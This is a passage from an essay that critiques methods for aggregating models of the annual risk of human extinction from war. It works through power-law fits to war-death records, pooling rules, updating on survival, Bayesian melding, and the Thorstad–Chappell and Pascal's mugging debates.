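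*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* calls an aggregate efficient if it uses all the forecasters' information without distorting it. The paper defines a mean broadly, as any method whose result stays between the lowest and highest forecasts. By that definition, no mean could have given the right answer for the two inspectors.

Grilo's 111 curves all use the same 20 years of data, so they aren't independent investigations. If they were, many low results could jointly justify a very low figure, even lower than most of the individual results. The generalised Pareto contains no facts about war that the Pareto lacks, so it can't supply the insider knowledge in Sevilla's example.

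The curves are rival hypotheses, like the engineer's two models of the dam. Before she visited the archive, she gave the cracked-dam model a weight of 1%, which made her overall probability of failure about 1 in 9,900 a year. Geometric pooling with the same weights gives about 1 in 910,000. Suppose she has the same information about 10,000 dams and her weights are right. About 100 of the dams have cracks, and about one of those will fail each year, but an insurer who relied on the geometric pool would expect one failure every 91 years.

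Each of Grilo's curves gives only the probability of extinction if that curve is correct. For someone who is unsure which curve is correct, the rules of probability therefore require the weighted arithmetic mean, however groups should form opinions. A defender of geometric pooling might cite the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List, who have argued that it suits people whose probabilities rest on shared information, while people with private information need a method that multiplies probabilities. Grilo's curves certainly rest on shared information, but Dietrich and List were discussing the opinions of people, who can weigh several hypotheses before stating a probability.

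Richard Pettigrew and Jonathan Weisberg treat geometric pooling as a way to benefit from evidence that other people have gathered. This rationale again fits forecasters better than curves.

The line between the two cases isn't always sharp. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who knows nothing about a subject and hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another. If this person thinks one expert is right but has no idea which, the experts are like rival models, and the answer is their mean, 5.5%. If each expert has sensibly considered all the evidence and their remaining differences are noise, the geometric pool of 3.2% may be better. The choice matters little when forecasts are this close together, but it matters enormously for the war curves, which are clearly rival hypotheses.

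### Medians that don't add up

Another defect of medians is that they can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%, even when exactly one of the possibilities must be true. Suppose three detectives agree that exactly one of three suspects committed a burglary, but each accuses a different one, giving that suspect a probability of 98% and the others 1% each. The median for each suspect is 1%, so the three medians add up to only 3%.

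| | Detective A | Detective B | Detective C | Median | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect 1 | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 33.3% |
| Suspect 2 | 1% | 98% | 1% | 1% | 33.3% |
| Suspect 3 | 1% | 1% | 98% | 1% | 33.3% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3% | 100% |

The medians sum to 3%, although everybody is certain that one of the three suspects did it. Someone who treated the medians as probabilities would sell a $1 ticket on each suspect that pays $100 if that suspect is guilty, collecting $3 in total and being certain to pay out $100. Taking the geometric mean of the odds for each suspect gives 14.6% each, which still sums to only 44%. Rescaling the results to sum to 100% fixes the problem in this case.

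Grilo's table of medians doesn't have this fault because its outcomes are nested, so a year in which war kills 10% of humanity is also a year in which it kills at least 1%. The fault can appear when someone splits the outcomes into separate bands, or adds up the median risks for several causes of extinction. If three models each assign a high risk to a different cause, the sum of the medians can leave out nearly all of the risk, even though every model's total is high.

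### A longer record

Grilo repeated the exercise in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024) with a catalogue of conflicts from 1400 to 2000 that includes civilian deaths. He scaled up the deaths in earlier centuries to allow for missing records, using rough guesses from Peter Brecke, who compiled the catalogue. The median result across the curves was 0 and the mean was 0.592% a year.

This time the Pareto gave a risk of 0 and the generalised Pareto gave 0.035% a year, the reverse of what he found before. He noticed that the generalised Pareto had the higher R² even though it clearly fit worse on a graph, which supports Clauset's warning. Anyone who had trusted either curve because of the first study would have had to switch to the other after the second.

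Because the results varied so much, Grilo now relied mainly on power laws fitted to smaller and smaller groups of the deadliest years. When he included all the years in which conflict killed more than about 0.1% of humanity, the estimated yearly extinction risk was roughly 0.001%. When he used only the 32 deadliest years, it fell to 8.98 × 10⁻¹². He preferred results from the far end of the tail and thought that 32 data points were probably enough for a reliable estimate.

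The 32 points probably represent far fewer than 32 independent observations. In his adjusted data, the deadliest years fall in the first half of the seventeenth century, and he attributes them to the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648). Most of the points may therefore come from a single war. The tolls in the deadliest 30 years also differ by a factor of less than 1.7, and a power law fitted to points so close together has to fall very steeply.

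## Can a model's prediction count against it?

Grilo told Clare that a model's weight should depend partly on what the model predicts. Probability theory permits this because it requires only that the weights, the models' predictions and the overall probability be consistent with one another. People may start from whichever they know best.

### Working in both directions

Suppose one model gives an event a high probability *h*, another gives it a low probability *l*, and the high-probability model has weight *W*. The overall probability is then

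*p* = *W* × *h* + (1 − *W*) × *l*

Someone who knows the weights can work out *p*. Someone who knows *p* can rearrange the formula and work out the weight:

*W* = (*p* − *l*) / (*h* − *l*)

The engineer with the old dam first gave the cracked-dam model a weight of 1%, which made the overall probability of failure about 1 in 9,900 a year. Suppose that instead of visiting the archive, she finds a register of dams built to the same design. It covers a million dam-years (the total years the dams have stood) and lists 20 failures, or 1 in 50,000 a year. If 1% of these dams had a crack, there should have been about 101 failures. With 20 failures, the formula gives a weight of about 0.19%, so she should cut the cracked-dam model's weight by about four fifths, even though she has learned nothing about the concrete in her own dam.

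Grilo reasons like the engineer with the register. He thinks history shows that the overall probability is tiny, and infers that the higher-risk models can have hardly any weight. Clare starts from the weights. He thinks nobody can justify giving those models almost no weight, and he accepts the overall probability that follows.

Starting from the weights can lead to serious errors. Suppose 365 preachers each name a different day next year as the end of the world, and someone gives each of them a 1% chance of being right. Those chances add up to 365%, but at most one preacher can be right, so the average weight can't exceed about 0.27%. We can work out this limit without hearing any of the preachers' arguments.

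Starting from the overall probability is better only if there is good evidence for it. The engineer's register lists 20 failures of similar dams, whereas the war record contains no extinctions. Even a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in the past, is hard to agree on. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants in its tournament who looked for a base rate for nuclear catastrophe most often answered zero. Some instead counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons, which gave one or two in 77 years, and some seemed to exclude the Second World War as an exception, which gave zero again. One team wrote that the choice of base rate could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more.

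A commenter on Grilo's first study of war deaths asked whether the same method would show that AI can't cause human extinction. A researcher could count the people killed by machines in traffic and factory accidents, find that they are a tiny share of humanity, and extrapolate. The commenter thought the mistake would be to put advanced AI in the same category as cars, and suggested that people who worry about extinction from war are also thinking of a new category of war. Grilo agreed about AI, which he compared to a new species, but thought past wars were a much better guide to future wars than past machine accidents are to AI. That seems right, but states have used nuclear weapons in war in only one year of the record.

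Clare also judged the overall probability directly. Grilo's figure from past wars, 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year, implies one extinction-level war in more than 15 trillion years. Clare pointed to a nuclear-armed state fighting a Western-backed Ukraine, more than 12,000 nuclear warheads and research on biological weapons, and didn't believe such a world could be so safe. Grilo replied that people could have said similar things before, and that people can't judge such small probabilities by intuition. A person's yearly risk of death is about 1%, so natural selection would hardly have favoured people who could tell an extinction risk of 10⁻¹⁴ from one of 0.01%. This argument is a good reason to distrust Clare's intuition, but it doesn't support Grilo's number.

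Clare also objected that overcoming such a low prior would take an unreasonable amount of evidence. To raise it to 0.01%, the evidence would have to multiply the odds by about 1.6 billion. Larger updates do happen, such as when someone reads in the newspaper that a particular lottery ticket has won and goes from a probability of 1 in 100 million to near certainty. A tiny prior can therefore be reasonable if it has a good basis. The rules of the lottery provide one, but it is doubtful whether 20 years of mostly non-nuclear war do.

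Grilo told Clare that he meant the figure neither as his best guess nor as a preliminary estimate for formal updating, though he saw some merit in the second use. His results ranged from 0 to 8.84% a year across all the curves and shares of civilian deaths he had tried. If his method had a fundamental flaw, he said, he would consider himself more clueless rather than fall back on some fraction of Clare's estimate. But someone who is clueless about the overall probability can't use that probability to limit the power-law curve's weight to 1 in 1.9 billion.

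### Testing the model's other predictions

We can't test a prediction of extinction by waiting to see whether it comes true, but a model that predicts extinction usually makes other predictions that we can check. For example, a cracked dam ought to leak. Suppose that 80% of cracked dams and 5% of sound ones have visible seepage, and the engineer finds none on hers. The probability of finding no seepage is 20% if the dam is cracked and 95% if it is sound, so the weight of the cracked-dam model falls from 1% to about 0.21%.

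The model loses weight here because its prediction failed, regardless of how alarming the model is. A model that gives a cracked dam a 1 in 10 chance of failing each year would lose the same proportion of its weight if it predicted the same seepage.

A statistician could test Grilo's war curves this way by fitting each one to data from the years before 1914, then checking what probability it gave to death tolls as high as those of the two world wars. Grilo instead ranked the curves by how well they matched the data they were fitted to.

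A test on other data could count against the low-risk curves as much as the high-risk ones. Grilo later used a record going back to 1400, in which conflict killed at least 0.395% of humanity in each of the 33 deadliest years. The worst toll in his first study was 0.300%, with civilians included. Any curve that treated 0.395% as practically impossible would do badly on the older data, although these data depend on rough corrections for missing records.

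Models of nuclear winter are harder to test. Volcanic eruptions also put particles into the upper atmosphere, but the institute notes that they may be a poor substitute for burning cities. Disagreement about these models was a major reason forecasters disagreed about extinction. One team said that most research on nuclear winter seemed to come from people who had campaigned for arms control, but that it was hard to tell whether the campaigning had led to the frightening models or the other way round.

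Suspicion about a researcher's motives can justify ignoring a result. If a campaigner would publish a frightening estimate whether or not nuclear winter is real, its publication is equally likely under both hypotheses and should not change the weight the forecaster gives to either. She should return to the probability she gave nuclear winter before reading the estimate, and she has no reason to go below it.

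Grilo also tried to discredit Ord's nuclear estimate by questioning his other estimates. Ord put the existential risk from asteroids and comets at about one in a million over a century. The asteroid study that Grilo had cited to Greenblatt gave an extinction risk of 2.2 × 10⁻¹² over the same period, about 450,000 times lower. It makes sense to discount an expert's other estimates if those that can be checked turn out too high, but Grilo was comparing one estimate with another, and Ord's also covers outcomes other than extinction. Even if Ord overestimated the risk from asteroids, which astronomers can track, that would be little evidence of how well he judged nuclear risk, which nobody can track in that way.

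### Survival as evidence

Humanity has survived every year of the war record, which is evidence against any model that made this unlikely. Grilo's first study covers 199 years. If a model gives a constant extinction risk of *r* a year, the likelihood of surviving all 199 years is (1 − *r*)¹⁹⁹.

| Yearly extinction risk in the model | Where the figure comes from | Likelihood of surviving 199 years |
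|---|---|---|
| 15.7% | top of the range Grilo reported, probably by mistake | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 2.95% | his highest result if soldiers make up half of the dead, his best guess | 0.0026 |
| 1% | chosen for comparison | 0.135 |
| 0.0122% | his power-law curve | 0.976 |
| 0.0005% | Ord's book, as Grilo converted it | 0.999 |

Updating on survival practically eliminates a model with a risk of 15.7% a year but hardly affects the power law. The most extreme results therefore lose their influence on the arithmetic mean of the curves. If all the curves begin with equal weight, the one with a risk of 2.95% contributes 242 times as much to the overall probability as the power law does, but after the update it contributes less than two thirds as much.

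The power law's contribution barely changes and is still about 17 million times Grilo's median. So survival gives him a good reason to reject the plain mean of 0.132% a year, but no reason to adopt an estimate close to the median.

A longer record would be more informative if the risk had been constant. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, and a risk of 0.0122% a year would have given it about a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of surviving that long. But nobody thinks that early humans could have killed everyone on Earth, and someone who attributes the danger to nuclear weapons can count only the years since 1945. The chance of surviving those 79 years is 45% even at a risk of 1% a year, and 99% at the power law's 0.0122%.

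One could also object to using survival as evidence at all, because nobody would be here to record an extinction. Anyone who looks at the record will find that humanity survived, whatever the risk was.

Grilo replied that people would still be here after wars that fell somewhat short of extinction, and there have been none. The death toll in the worst year of his data would have had to be about 330 times higher to kill everyone. This is a good reply to models that expect many such wars for each extinction. Suppose a model assigns a 1% annual probability to extinction and a further 2% to a war that kills at least a tenth of humanity but leaves survivors. The chance of seeing no war of the second kind in 199 years would then be about 1 in 56.

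The power law does much better on this test. By Grilo's figures, it implies a yearly chance of about 0.07% that a war kills at least a tenth of humanity but not everyone, so the chance of seeing no such war in 199 years is 87%. The absence of such a war is therefore very weak evidence against the power law, though slightly stronger than humanity's survival.

Grilo's reply doesn't help against a model in which the danger is all or nothing. Carl Shulman's example of a hidden arsenal of biological weapons is close to this, since the arsenal might do no damage until a state used it.

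Some philosophers reject the objection. In a well-known example from John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and they all miss. He could never have observed his own death, yet he has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. By the same reasoning, people can treat humanity's survival as evidence that the risk was low. Others think that observers have to take into account that they could only have seen one outcome. This disagreement makes little difference to the models in this dispute, because survival is very weak evidence against a risk of 0.0122% a year or less.

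### Melding two priors

Evidence can also be about the event itself, as the register of dams was. The engineer would estimate a 1% chance of a crack from her knowledge of concrete and a 0.19% chance from the register. If she doesn't want to discard either estimate, she needs a way to combine them.

The statisticians David Poole and Adrian Raftery published a method for this, *Bayesian melding*, in 2000. They designed it for deterministic simulation models, which always give the same output for the same inputs. For example, a model might calculate the number of whales in a population from birth and death rates. Biologists may have evidence about the rates and separate evidence about the number of whales. This gives them priors on both the model's inputs and its output, and these priors often conflict.

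An earlier method called Bayesian synthesis could give different answers depending on how the researcher wrote the model down, for instance in terms of a growth rate or a doubling time. Melding avoids this problem in the following way:

1. The researcher runs the model on inputs drawn from their prior, which gives a distribution *f* for the output.
2. She combines *f* with her separate prior on the output, *g*, by geometric pooling. If she trusts both equally, she takes the square root of *f* × *g* at each value and rescales the results to sum to 1.
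3. She multiplies the weight of each set of inputs by the pooled probability of its output divided by the probability *f* gave it.

She can then update on any further data with Bayes' rule.

For the dam, the probability that the failure rate is 1 in 100 is 1% under *f* and 0.19% under *g*. Pooling them gives 0.44%, which makes the overall probability of failure about 1 in 22,400 a year. If the original 1% had consisted of 0.6% for a crack and 0.4% for an eroded foundation, with the same failure rate for both, melding would reduce each by the same proportion, to about 0.26% and 0.17%.

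Melding therefore does what Grilo recommends, and gives assumptions less weight because of the result they lead to. But the prior on the output has to come from evidence that the researcher hasn't already used for the inputs. She also has to decide how much to trust each prior, and the answer can depend heavily on that decision.

Grilo's final estimate for nuclear war, 5.93 × 10⁻¹², resembles the result of melding. His model has inputs such as the number of detonations and the amount of soot, and its output is a risk of 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year. The war record gives a separate figure for extinction from war, 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴. If these are the medians of two equally wide lognormal distributions and he trusts both equally, melding gives a lognormal distribution whose median is the geometric mean of the two figures, which equals his final estimate.

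However, the overall probability is the mean of that distribution, which is higher than the median. The two original distributions probably also differ in width, since the curves fitted to the war record gave results from 0 to 2.95% a year even when soldiers were assumed to be half of the dead. If the estimate from the war record is twice as uncertain as the nuclear model's on a logarithmic scale, the median rises to about 9 × 10⁻¹¹, or 15 times Grilo's figure. As the war record estimate becomes more uncertain, the median approaches the nuclear model's 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰.

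### If a war killed a tenth of humanity

In his discussion with Greenblatt, Grilo gave another reason to distrust the high-risk curves. The yearly risk of extinction equals the chance that war kills at least a tenth of humanity in a year, multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone if it kills that many. Grilo found that for the curves with an extinction risk of at least 0.0122% a year, the second chance is at least 14.8%, which he considered "super high".

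This argument is more promising than an appeal to the median because it lets people reason about how a war that had killed 800 million people might go on to kill the other seven billion.

Clare found the argument intuitively compelling. He thought 14.8% was high, though perhaps not ludicrously high. He reasoned that past events had probably killed at least a tenth of humanity, that the Second World War had come within a factor of ten of doing so, and that the capacity to wage war had grown since. He therefore thought it reasonable to put the yearly chance of a war that deadly at 1% or more, and suggested that his own estimate might be about ten times too high. Grilo pointed out that 14.8% was the chance of extinction after at least a tenth of humanity had died, whereas Clare's 1% was the chance of those deaths occurring.

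Clare had mixed up two probabilities, but his 1% still shows a weakness in Grilo's check. Dividing the yearly extinction risk of 0.0122% by the 14.8% chance that a war that kills a tenth of humanity kills everyone gives a 0.082% yearly chance of such a war, or about one in 1,200 years. If the chance is really 1% a year, the same extinction risk requires only a 1.2% chance that such a war kills everyone. So the 14.8% comes from the curves Grilo fitted, and a different kind of model could give the same extinction risk without it.

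That said, 1% a year is hard to defend. At that rate, there would have been an 86% chance of at least one such year between 1816 and 2014. The years since 1945 are more relevant to modern weapons and provide little evidence against the 1% figure, but forecasters in the tournament were also less pessimistic than Clare. The superforecasters' median of 4% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 is about 0.05% a year, and the 8% given by experts on the subject is about 0.11%. For the extinction risk to reach 0.0122% a year, the chance that such a catastrophe kills everyone would have to be 23% using the superforecasters' figure, or 11% using the experts'.

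The forecasters' answers also show roughly how high they think that chance is. The table gives the median forecast for extinction by a given year divided by the median forecast for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Experts on the subject | 2% | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 3% | 5.5% | 9.7% |

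All these ratios are below 14.8%, which supports Grilo's view that 14.8% is too high. They also rise with the length of the forecast period. Perhaps the forecasters expected nuclear catastrophes to become deadlier, or perhaps people can't divide up such small probabilities consistently. In a separate survey of college graduates, the ratio by 2100 was 20%.

Grilo also cited forecasts from Metaculus, whose users gave a 5% chance that a nuclear catastrophe would kill 95% of humanity if it killed at least a tenth, and a 10% chance for a biological catastrophe. Grilo thought humanity would be far from extinct even after a 95% loss, since about 400 million people would be left.

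Arden Koehler of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours had made a related criticism of Clare's work. She argued that a war would be unlikely to continue once it had killed 90% or more of the population. Her argument doesn't depend on the war record, and it gives a reason to expect the power law to fail at death tolls short of extinction. But famine or an engineered disease could keep killing people after the fighting stopped.

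These arguments justify lowering the power law's estimate, and Clare guessed that it should be lowered by a factor of ten. Grilo replied that the extinction risk falls much faster than the 14.8% does. On the curve where the chance of extinction after losing a tenth of humanity is 1.44%, the yearly extinction risk is 3.41 × 10⁻⁷, about 360 times lower than the power law's.

Only a factor of ten in that difference comes from the chance Grilo was criticising. The other factor of 35 arises because this curve also makes a war that kills a tenth of humanity much less likely, at about once in 42,000 years. Grilo's check doesn't support that lower frequency. Keeping the power law's 0.082% and replacing 14.8% with 1.44% gives an extinction risk of about 0.0012% a year, which is ten times lower, as Clare had guessed.

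To get Grilo's 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ this way, the chance that everyone dies after a war kills a tenth of humanity would have to be about 1 in 13 billion. Grilo suspected that 14.8% was many orders of magnitude too high, but he would need separate evidence to show that it was nine or ten orders too high.

### Distance from the median

Grilo also told Greenblatt that predictions should get less weight the further they are from the median. In the comments on his 2024 study, *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, he told Kwa that nobody should raise their best guess to Clare's 0.01% a year just because one model gives that result. He is right, but giving the model a weight of 1 in 111 raises the best guess only to about one in a million a year, and lowering it further requires a reason to think the model is wrong.

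A model's distance from the median isn't such a reason, because it depends on which other models happen to be on the list. If the engineer adds nine slight variations of the sound-dam model to her spreadsheet, the cracked-dam model becomes one of eleven and looks like an outlier, but the dam is no less likely to have a crack. Grilo's list came from a software library. If its programmers added a hundred more curves with thin tails, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction could fall to zero, even though the risk itself hadn't changed.

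An outlier deserves suspicion when the numbers are separate measurements of the same thing. If nine thermometers in a room read 20 °C and a tenth reads 60 °C, the tenth is probably broken. But the results of the war curves follow from different assumptions, and nine of them can agree because they share a mistake.

In support of his rule, Grilo quoted an essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky argued that people should adjust a very noisy estimate towards what they had reason to expect before they saw it. This is sound, but that prior expectation can't come from the other estimates on the list. The 33 best-fitting curves, which give a risk of practically zero, can't serve as a prior for the 34th because they come from the same library and from data on the same 20 years of war.

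### Counting the war record twice

*Double counting* means using the same evidence twice as if it were two independent pieces. The dam's 200 years of survival reduced the engineer's weight for the cracked-dam model to 0.135%. If she applied Bayes' rule to the same 200 years again, the weight would fall to 0.018%, and her overall probability of failure would be about 1 in 355,000 a year, when it should be 1 in 69,000. By repeating the step, she could become as certain as she liked that the cracked-dam model was wrong, without any new evidence.

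Grilo told Clare that a high extinction risk goes against the low prior set by historical conflicts. Whether this is double counting depends on which model Grilo is arguing against.

Grilo fitted the power-law curve to the war record, so its result already reflects the record. If he then uses the record as a prior against the curve, he counts it twice. The argument is also circular, because he got the low prior by taking the median of all the curves, and the median ignores how high the power law's result is. The same problem affects his argument against Clare's estimate, which comes from a power law that Braumoeller had fitted to past wars. Koehler's point about wars running out of people to fight them and Grilo's point that deaths can't exceed the population don't have this problem.

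Neither Ord's estimate nor the hypothesis that an all-out war would release hidden biological weapons was fitted to the war record, so Grilo can fairly use the record against each of them once. How much this lowers their weight depends on how unlikely the record would be if they were true. Suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity. With Grilo's 1.31% yearly chance of nuclear war, humanity would have had a 99.9% chance of surviving the 79 years since 1945. The biological weapons hypothesis also implies nothing about how many people die in wars without nuclear weapons. The mild record is therefore about as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, and can hardly reduce the hypothesis's weight.

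Treating Grilo's two studies of war deaths as independent carries a similar risk. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* concludes that its results suggest "yet again" an astronomically low prior. But the second study's period includes 185 of the 199 years in the first, so the agreement confirms very little for those years. The second study does add the years from 1400 to 1815, and after Grilo's corrections for missing records, the worst of them were deadlier than any year in the first.

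## How fast must weight fall as predicted risk rises?

Grilo thinks a model should get less weight the more extinction risk it predicts. This leads to an estimate as low as his only if the weight falls steeply enough.

### Eleven models

Suppose someone has eleven models of the same catastrophe. The first gives it a probability of 10⁻¹² a year, the second 10⁻¹¹, and so on up to 10⁻² for the eleventh. To make the weight fall as the risk rises, give each model a weight proportional to

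1 / risk^*a*

The number *a* sets how fast weight falls as predicted risk rises. With *a* = 0, all eleven models get equal weight. With *a* = 1, a model that predicts ten times as much risk as another gets a tenth of its weight, and with *a* = 2 it gets a hundredth.

| *a* | Weight of the riskiest model | Overall probability per year | Share of it from the riskiest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 11 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 90% |
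| 0.5 | 1 in 146,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 68% |
| 1 | 1 in 11 billion | 9.9 × 10⁻¹² | 9% |
| 2 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² | practically 0% |

When *a* is 1, the fall in weight exactly offsets the rise in predicted risk, so every model contributes the same amount to the overall probability. When *a* is below 1, the models that predict the highest risk contribute most of that probability, and when *a* is above 1, the models that predict the lowest risk do.

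In the second row, the riskiest model has a weight of only 1 in 146,000 but supplies 68% of the total, and the total is 100,000 times what the safest model predicts. To get Grilo's final figure of 5.93 × 10⁻¹² from this list, *a* would have to be about 1.05, so the weight would have to fall slightly faster than the risk rises.

A rule that steep makes the answer depend on the most optimistic model. Suppose someone adds eight models to the list, with risks from 10⁻¹³ down to 10⁻²⁰. With equal weights, the overall probability falls only from 1.0 × 10⁻³ to 5.8 × 10⁻⁴. With *a* = 1, it falls from 9.9 × 10⁻¹² to 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹, because the model that predicts 10⁻²⁰ gets 90% of the weight only because its prediction is the lowest.

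Humanity's survival doesn't justify such a rule. If the eleven models start with equal weights, updating on survival through the 199 years in Grilo's first war study lowers the overall probability they give only from 1.0 × 10⁻³ to about 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. That survival is almost equally likely whether the risk is 10⁻¹¹ or 10⁻¹², so there must be another reason to give a model that predicts the lower risk ten times the weight.

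### Chappell and Thorstad

Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, warns against relying on whichever model seems most likely to be true. Ord and colleagues argue that a flaw in the reasoning behind a very low estimate may be much more likely than the estimated event. Chappell extends this argument to stakes, meaning how much good or harm depends on a decision. He argues that a 1% credence in a model with extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, even if all the models that share the other 99% have low stakes. The exception is when another model has comparable stakes in the opposite direction.

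For example, a project's value might be 1 under a model with 99% of the weight and a million under another with 1%. The second model then accounts for 10,000 of the expected value of about 10,001.

Chappell was defending longtermism, the view that people should give great importance to how their actions affect the far future. He criticised a 2022 paper by the philosopher David Thorstad about the value of reducing existential risk. Thorstad had argued that if the risk is high in every century, preventing one catastrophe achieves little, because another will probably follow soon. Prevention would be far more valuable under the *time of perils* hypothesis, on which existential risk is high now but will soon fall and then stay low for a very long time.

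Thorstad thought the hypothesis was probably false. Chappell answered that a hypothesis that is probably false can still account for most of the expected value. To show that the stakes are low, Thorstad would have to show that its probability is negligible.

Thorstad replied in December 2025 with *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, a post on his blog, Reflective Altruism. He objected to people who answer criticism of an implausible claim by giving the claim a small but useful probability without new evidence. Besides Chappell, he cited a blogger who gave a 0.01% chance to a future with 10⁵² happy people. Reducing extinction risk by 1 in 10²⁰ would then create 10²⁸ lives in expectation. Thorstad wanted "extended and rigorous argument" before anyone used such a probability.

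Thorstad pointed out that people can always name more possibilities with huge stakes, such as somebody tying up everyone in the future and making them listen to Christmas carols forever. He wouldn't hesitate to give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. There are countless strong claims like this about the far future, and most must have tiny probabilities because they can't all be true. He concluded that such a claim should have a trivial probability by default.

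He also noted that the time of perils hypothesis, in the versions that make the future most valuable, combines several claims:

- Existential risk is very high now, perhaps 10% to 20% this century.
- It will drop quickly within a few centuries.
- The risk per century will fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude.
- It will then stay low, without exception, for something like a million or a billion years.

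Someone who gives all four together a probability of 1% must give them an average probability of about 32%, with each judged assuming the earlier ones are true. An average of 1 in 5,600 would give a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁵. Thorstad thought it wasn't obvious that the combination deserved even that much.

In the comments, Chappell protested that Thorstad had misread him. He said the 1% was an illustration for readers with priors roughly similar to his own, and he hadn't been trying to persuade anyone who considered the hypothesis negligible. He also thought reasonable people could disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with. For instance, he thought Thorstad ruled out that humanity will settle other star systems within two thousand years, which he considered extremely overconfident. If Thorstad treated his own priors as the default and demanded extensive argument from everyone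 else, Chappell said, that was "just stacking the deck."

Another forum member, David Mathers, thought the carols were a poor comparison because they require something very specific, whereas there are many ways for existential risk to be high for a while and then very low. People also generally want to avoid disasters, so they may act to bring the risk down and keep it down. Mathers suspected that Thorstad was wrong to give the time of perils an extremely low probability, but he was far from sure.

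Thorstad is right that a hypothesis with many alternatives should usually start with a very low probability if it is a detailed story, such as one in which a particular state releases a particular engineered virus during a nuclear war. But the claim that a nuclear war would have at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity covers every route to extinction, and its main alternatives are a few other ranges of probability. The weights on these ranges must add up to 1, but that doesn't make the weights on the highest ranges tiny.

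An extremely low weight needs support too. Thorstad wrote that he doesn't state his own probability for the time of perils in academic papers because, if he ended one by putting it at around 10⁻¹⁰⁰, readers would rightly object that he hadn't adequately supported the figure. The same objection applies to Grilo, whose estimate allows a weight of at most 1 in 843,000 on models that predict at least as much risk as Ord does. Lack of evidence alone justifies neither a weight that low nor a weight of 1%.

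Thorstad also warned that the gambit gets weaker each time people repeat it. Each assumption with a probability of 1% divides the expected value by 100. Longtermists who begin with 10⁵⁰ future people can make several such assumptions and still have a large expected value, but a critic of Grilo can make far fewer. Even a model that makes extinction in a given year certain contributes only 10⁻¹² to the overall probability if it depends on six such assumptions, which is less than Grilo's estimate. With five, it contributes 10⁻¹⁰, which is well above that estimate.

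### Pascal's mugging

Grilo later told Chappell that people are often sensitive to astronomically high stakes but not to the astronomically low weights those stakes imply, as in Pascal's mugging.

In Yudkowsky's (2007) original version of *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger asks for five dollars. The stranger claims to have magic powers from outside our world, supposedly a computer simulation, and threatens to use them to create and kill an unimaginable number of simulated people if the victim refuses. The victim is almost certain the stranger is lying. But if she multiplies the number of lives by any ordinary small probability, the result is still enormous, so she should apparently pay.

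One defence is to give complicated hypotheses a low prior. A standard rule halves the prior for every extra bit (a single 0 or 1) needed to describe the hypothesis, so a 20-bit hypothesis has a prior of about one in a million. Yudkowsky returned to the problem in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), where the stranger promises to save lives instead. Suppose the stranger offers to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives. A full description of the stranger's powers and motives might take more than 332 bits, which would make the prior less than about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and cancel out the promised reward.

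The stranger can easily get round this defence by offering to save a googolplex lives. A googolplex (1 followed by a googol zeros) is vastly larger but takes hardly any more information to describe, so the stakes rise much faster than the prior falls.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the prior should fall in proportion to the size of the claimed effect. If the fate of *X* people depends on one person's decision, only a tiny fraction of those people can be in that position, so your prior that you are that person should be around 1/*X*. Multiplying this by *X* lives gives a result that doesn't depend on *X*, as in the row of the table where *a* is 1. The stranger gains nothing by naming a bigger number and has to provide evidence instead. If the victim sees evidence that is a million times more likely if the offer is genuine than if it is not, she should treat her five dollars as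 saving about a million lives, however many the stranger promised.

Yudkowsky showed that this has odd consequences. In his example, the stranger opens a blazing portal in the sky, and the victim still refuses to pay. She explains that no evidence could overcome a prior of one in a googolplex, because it would always be more likely that her neurons had rearranged themselves and produced a false experience. Later, a colleague at her physics institute discovers simple equations that fit everything astronomers know about dark energy. The victim rejects them because they imply that humanity could have a googolplex descendants, whose existence would depend on people alive today.

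The penalty is easier to overcome when the numbers are smaller. Yudkowsky considered a future of 10⁸⁰ centuries of life that depends on the roughly 100 billion humans who have lived so far. Under Hanson's penalty, the prior of being one of those humans is around 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and he estimated that the eyes send the brain about a million bits a second. He still found the penalty unsatisfactory, but couldn't think of a better prior than one that combines it with the penalty on complexity.

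A simpler response is to be extremely confident that the stranger is lying or mistaken. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* calls this the most promising way to justify keeping one's wallet. It concedes that someone who gives large stakes a low prior might still take some long-shot gambles and encounter evidence that outweighs the prior.

Like Grilo, Chappell tends to give a mugger's claim of astronomical stakes a proportionately negligible probability. But he finds it much more credible that reducing existential risk has astronomical stakes, so he doesn't lower the probability in the same way there.

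### Stakes without a limit

The penalty on large stakes has a mathematical basis that a penalty on high risk lacks. Suppose the number of lives at stake has no upper limit, and each model in an infinite list has ten times as many at stake as the one before. If the weights are proportional to 1/stakes, every model adds the same amount to the expected value, making it infinite. With weights proportional to 1/stakes^*a*, the expected value is finite only if *a* is greater than 1.

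An exchange under Chappell's essay shows how easily an expected value can become infinite. Toby Crisford, a forum member, argued that both sides of the time of perils dispute need extreme confidence, since someone who gives the hypothesis a 10% chance must be almost certain that humanity won't die out in some distant century if it survives until then. He withdrew the objection when he realised that the risk need only fall in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of the century.

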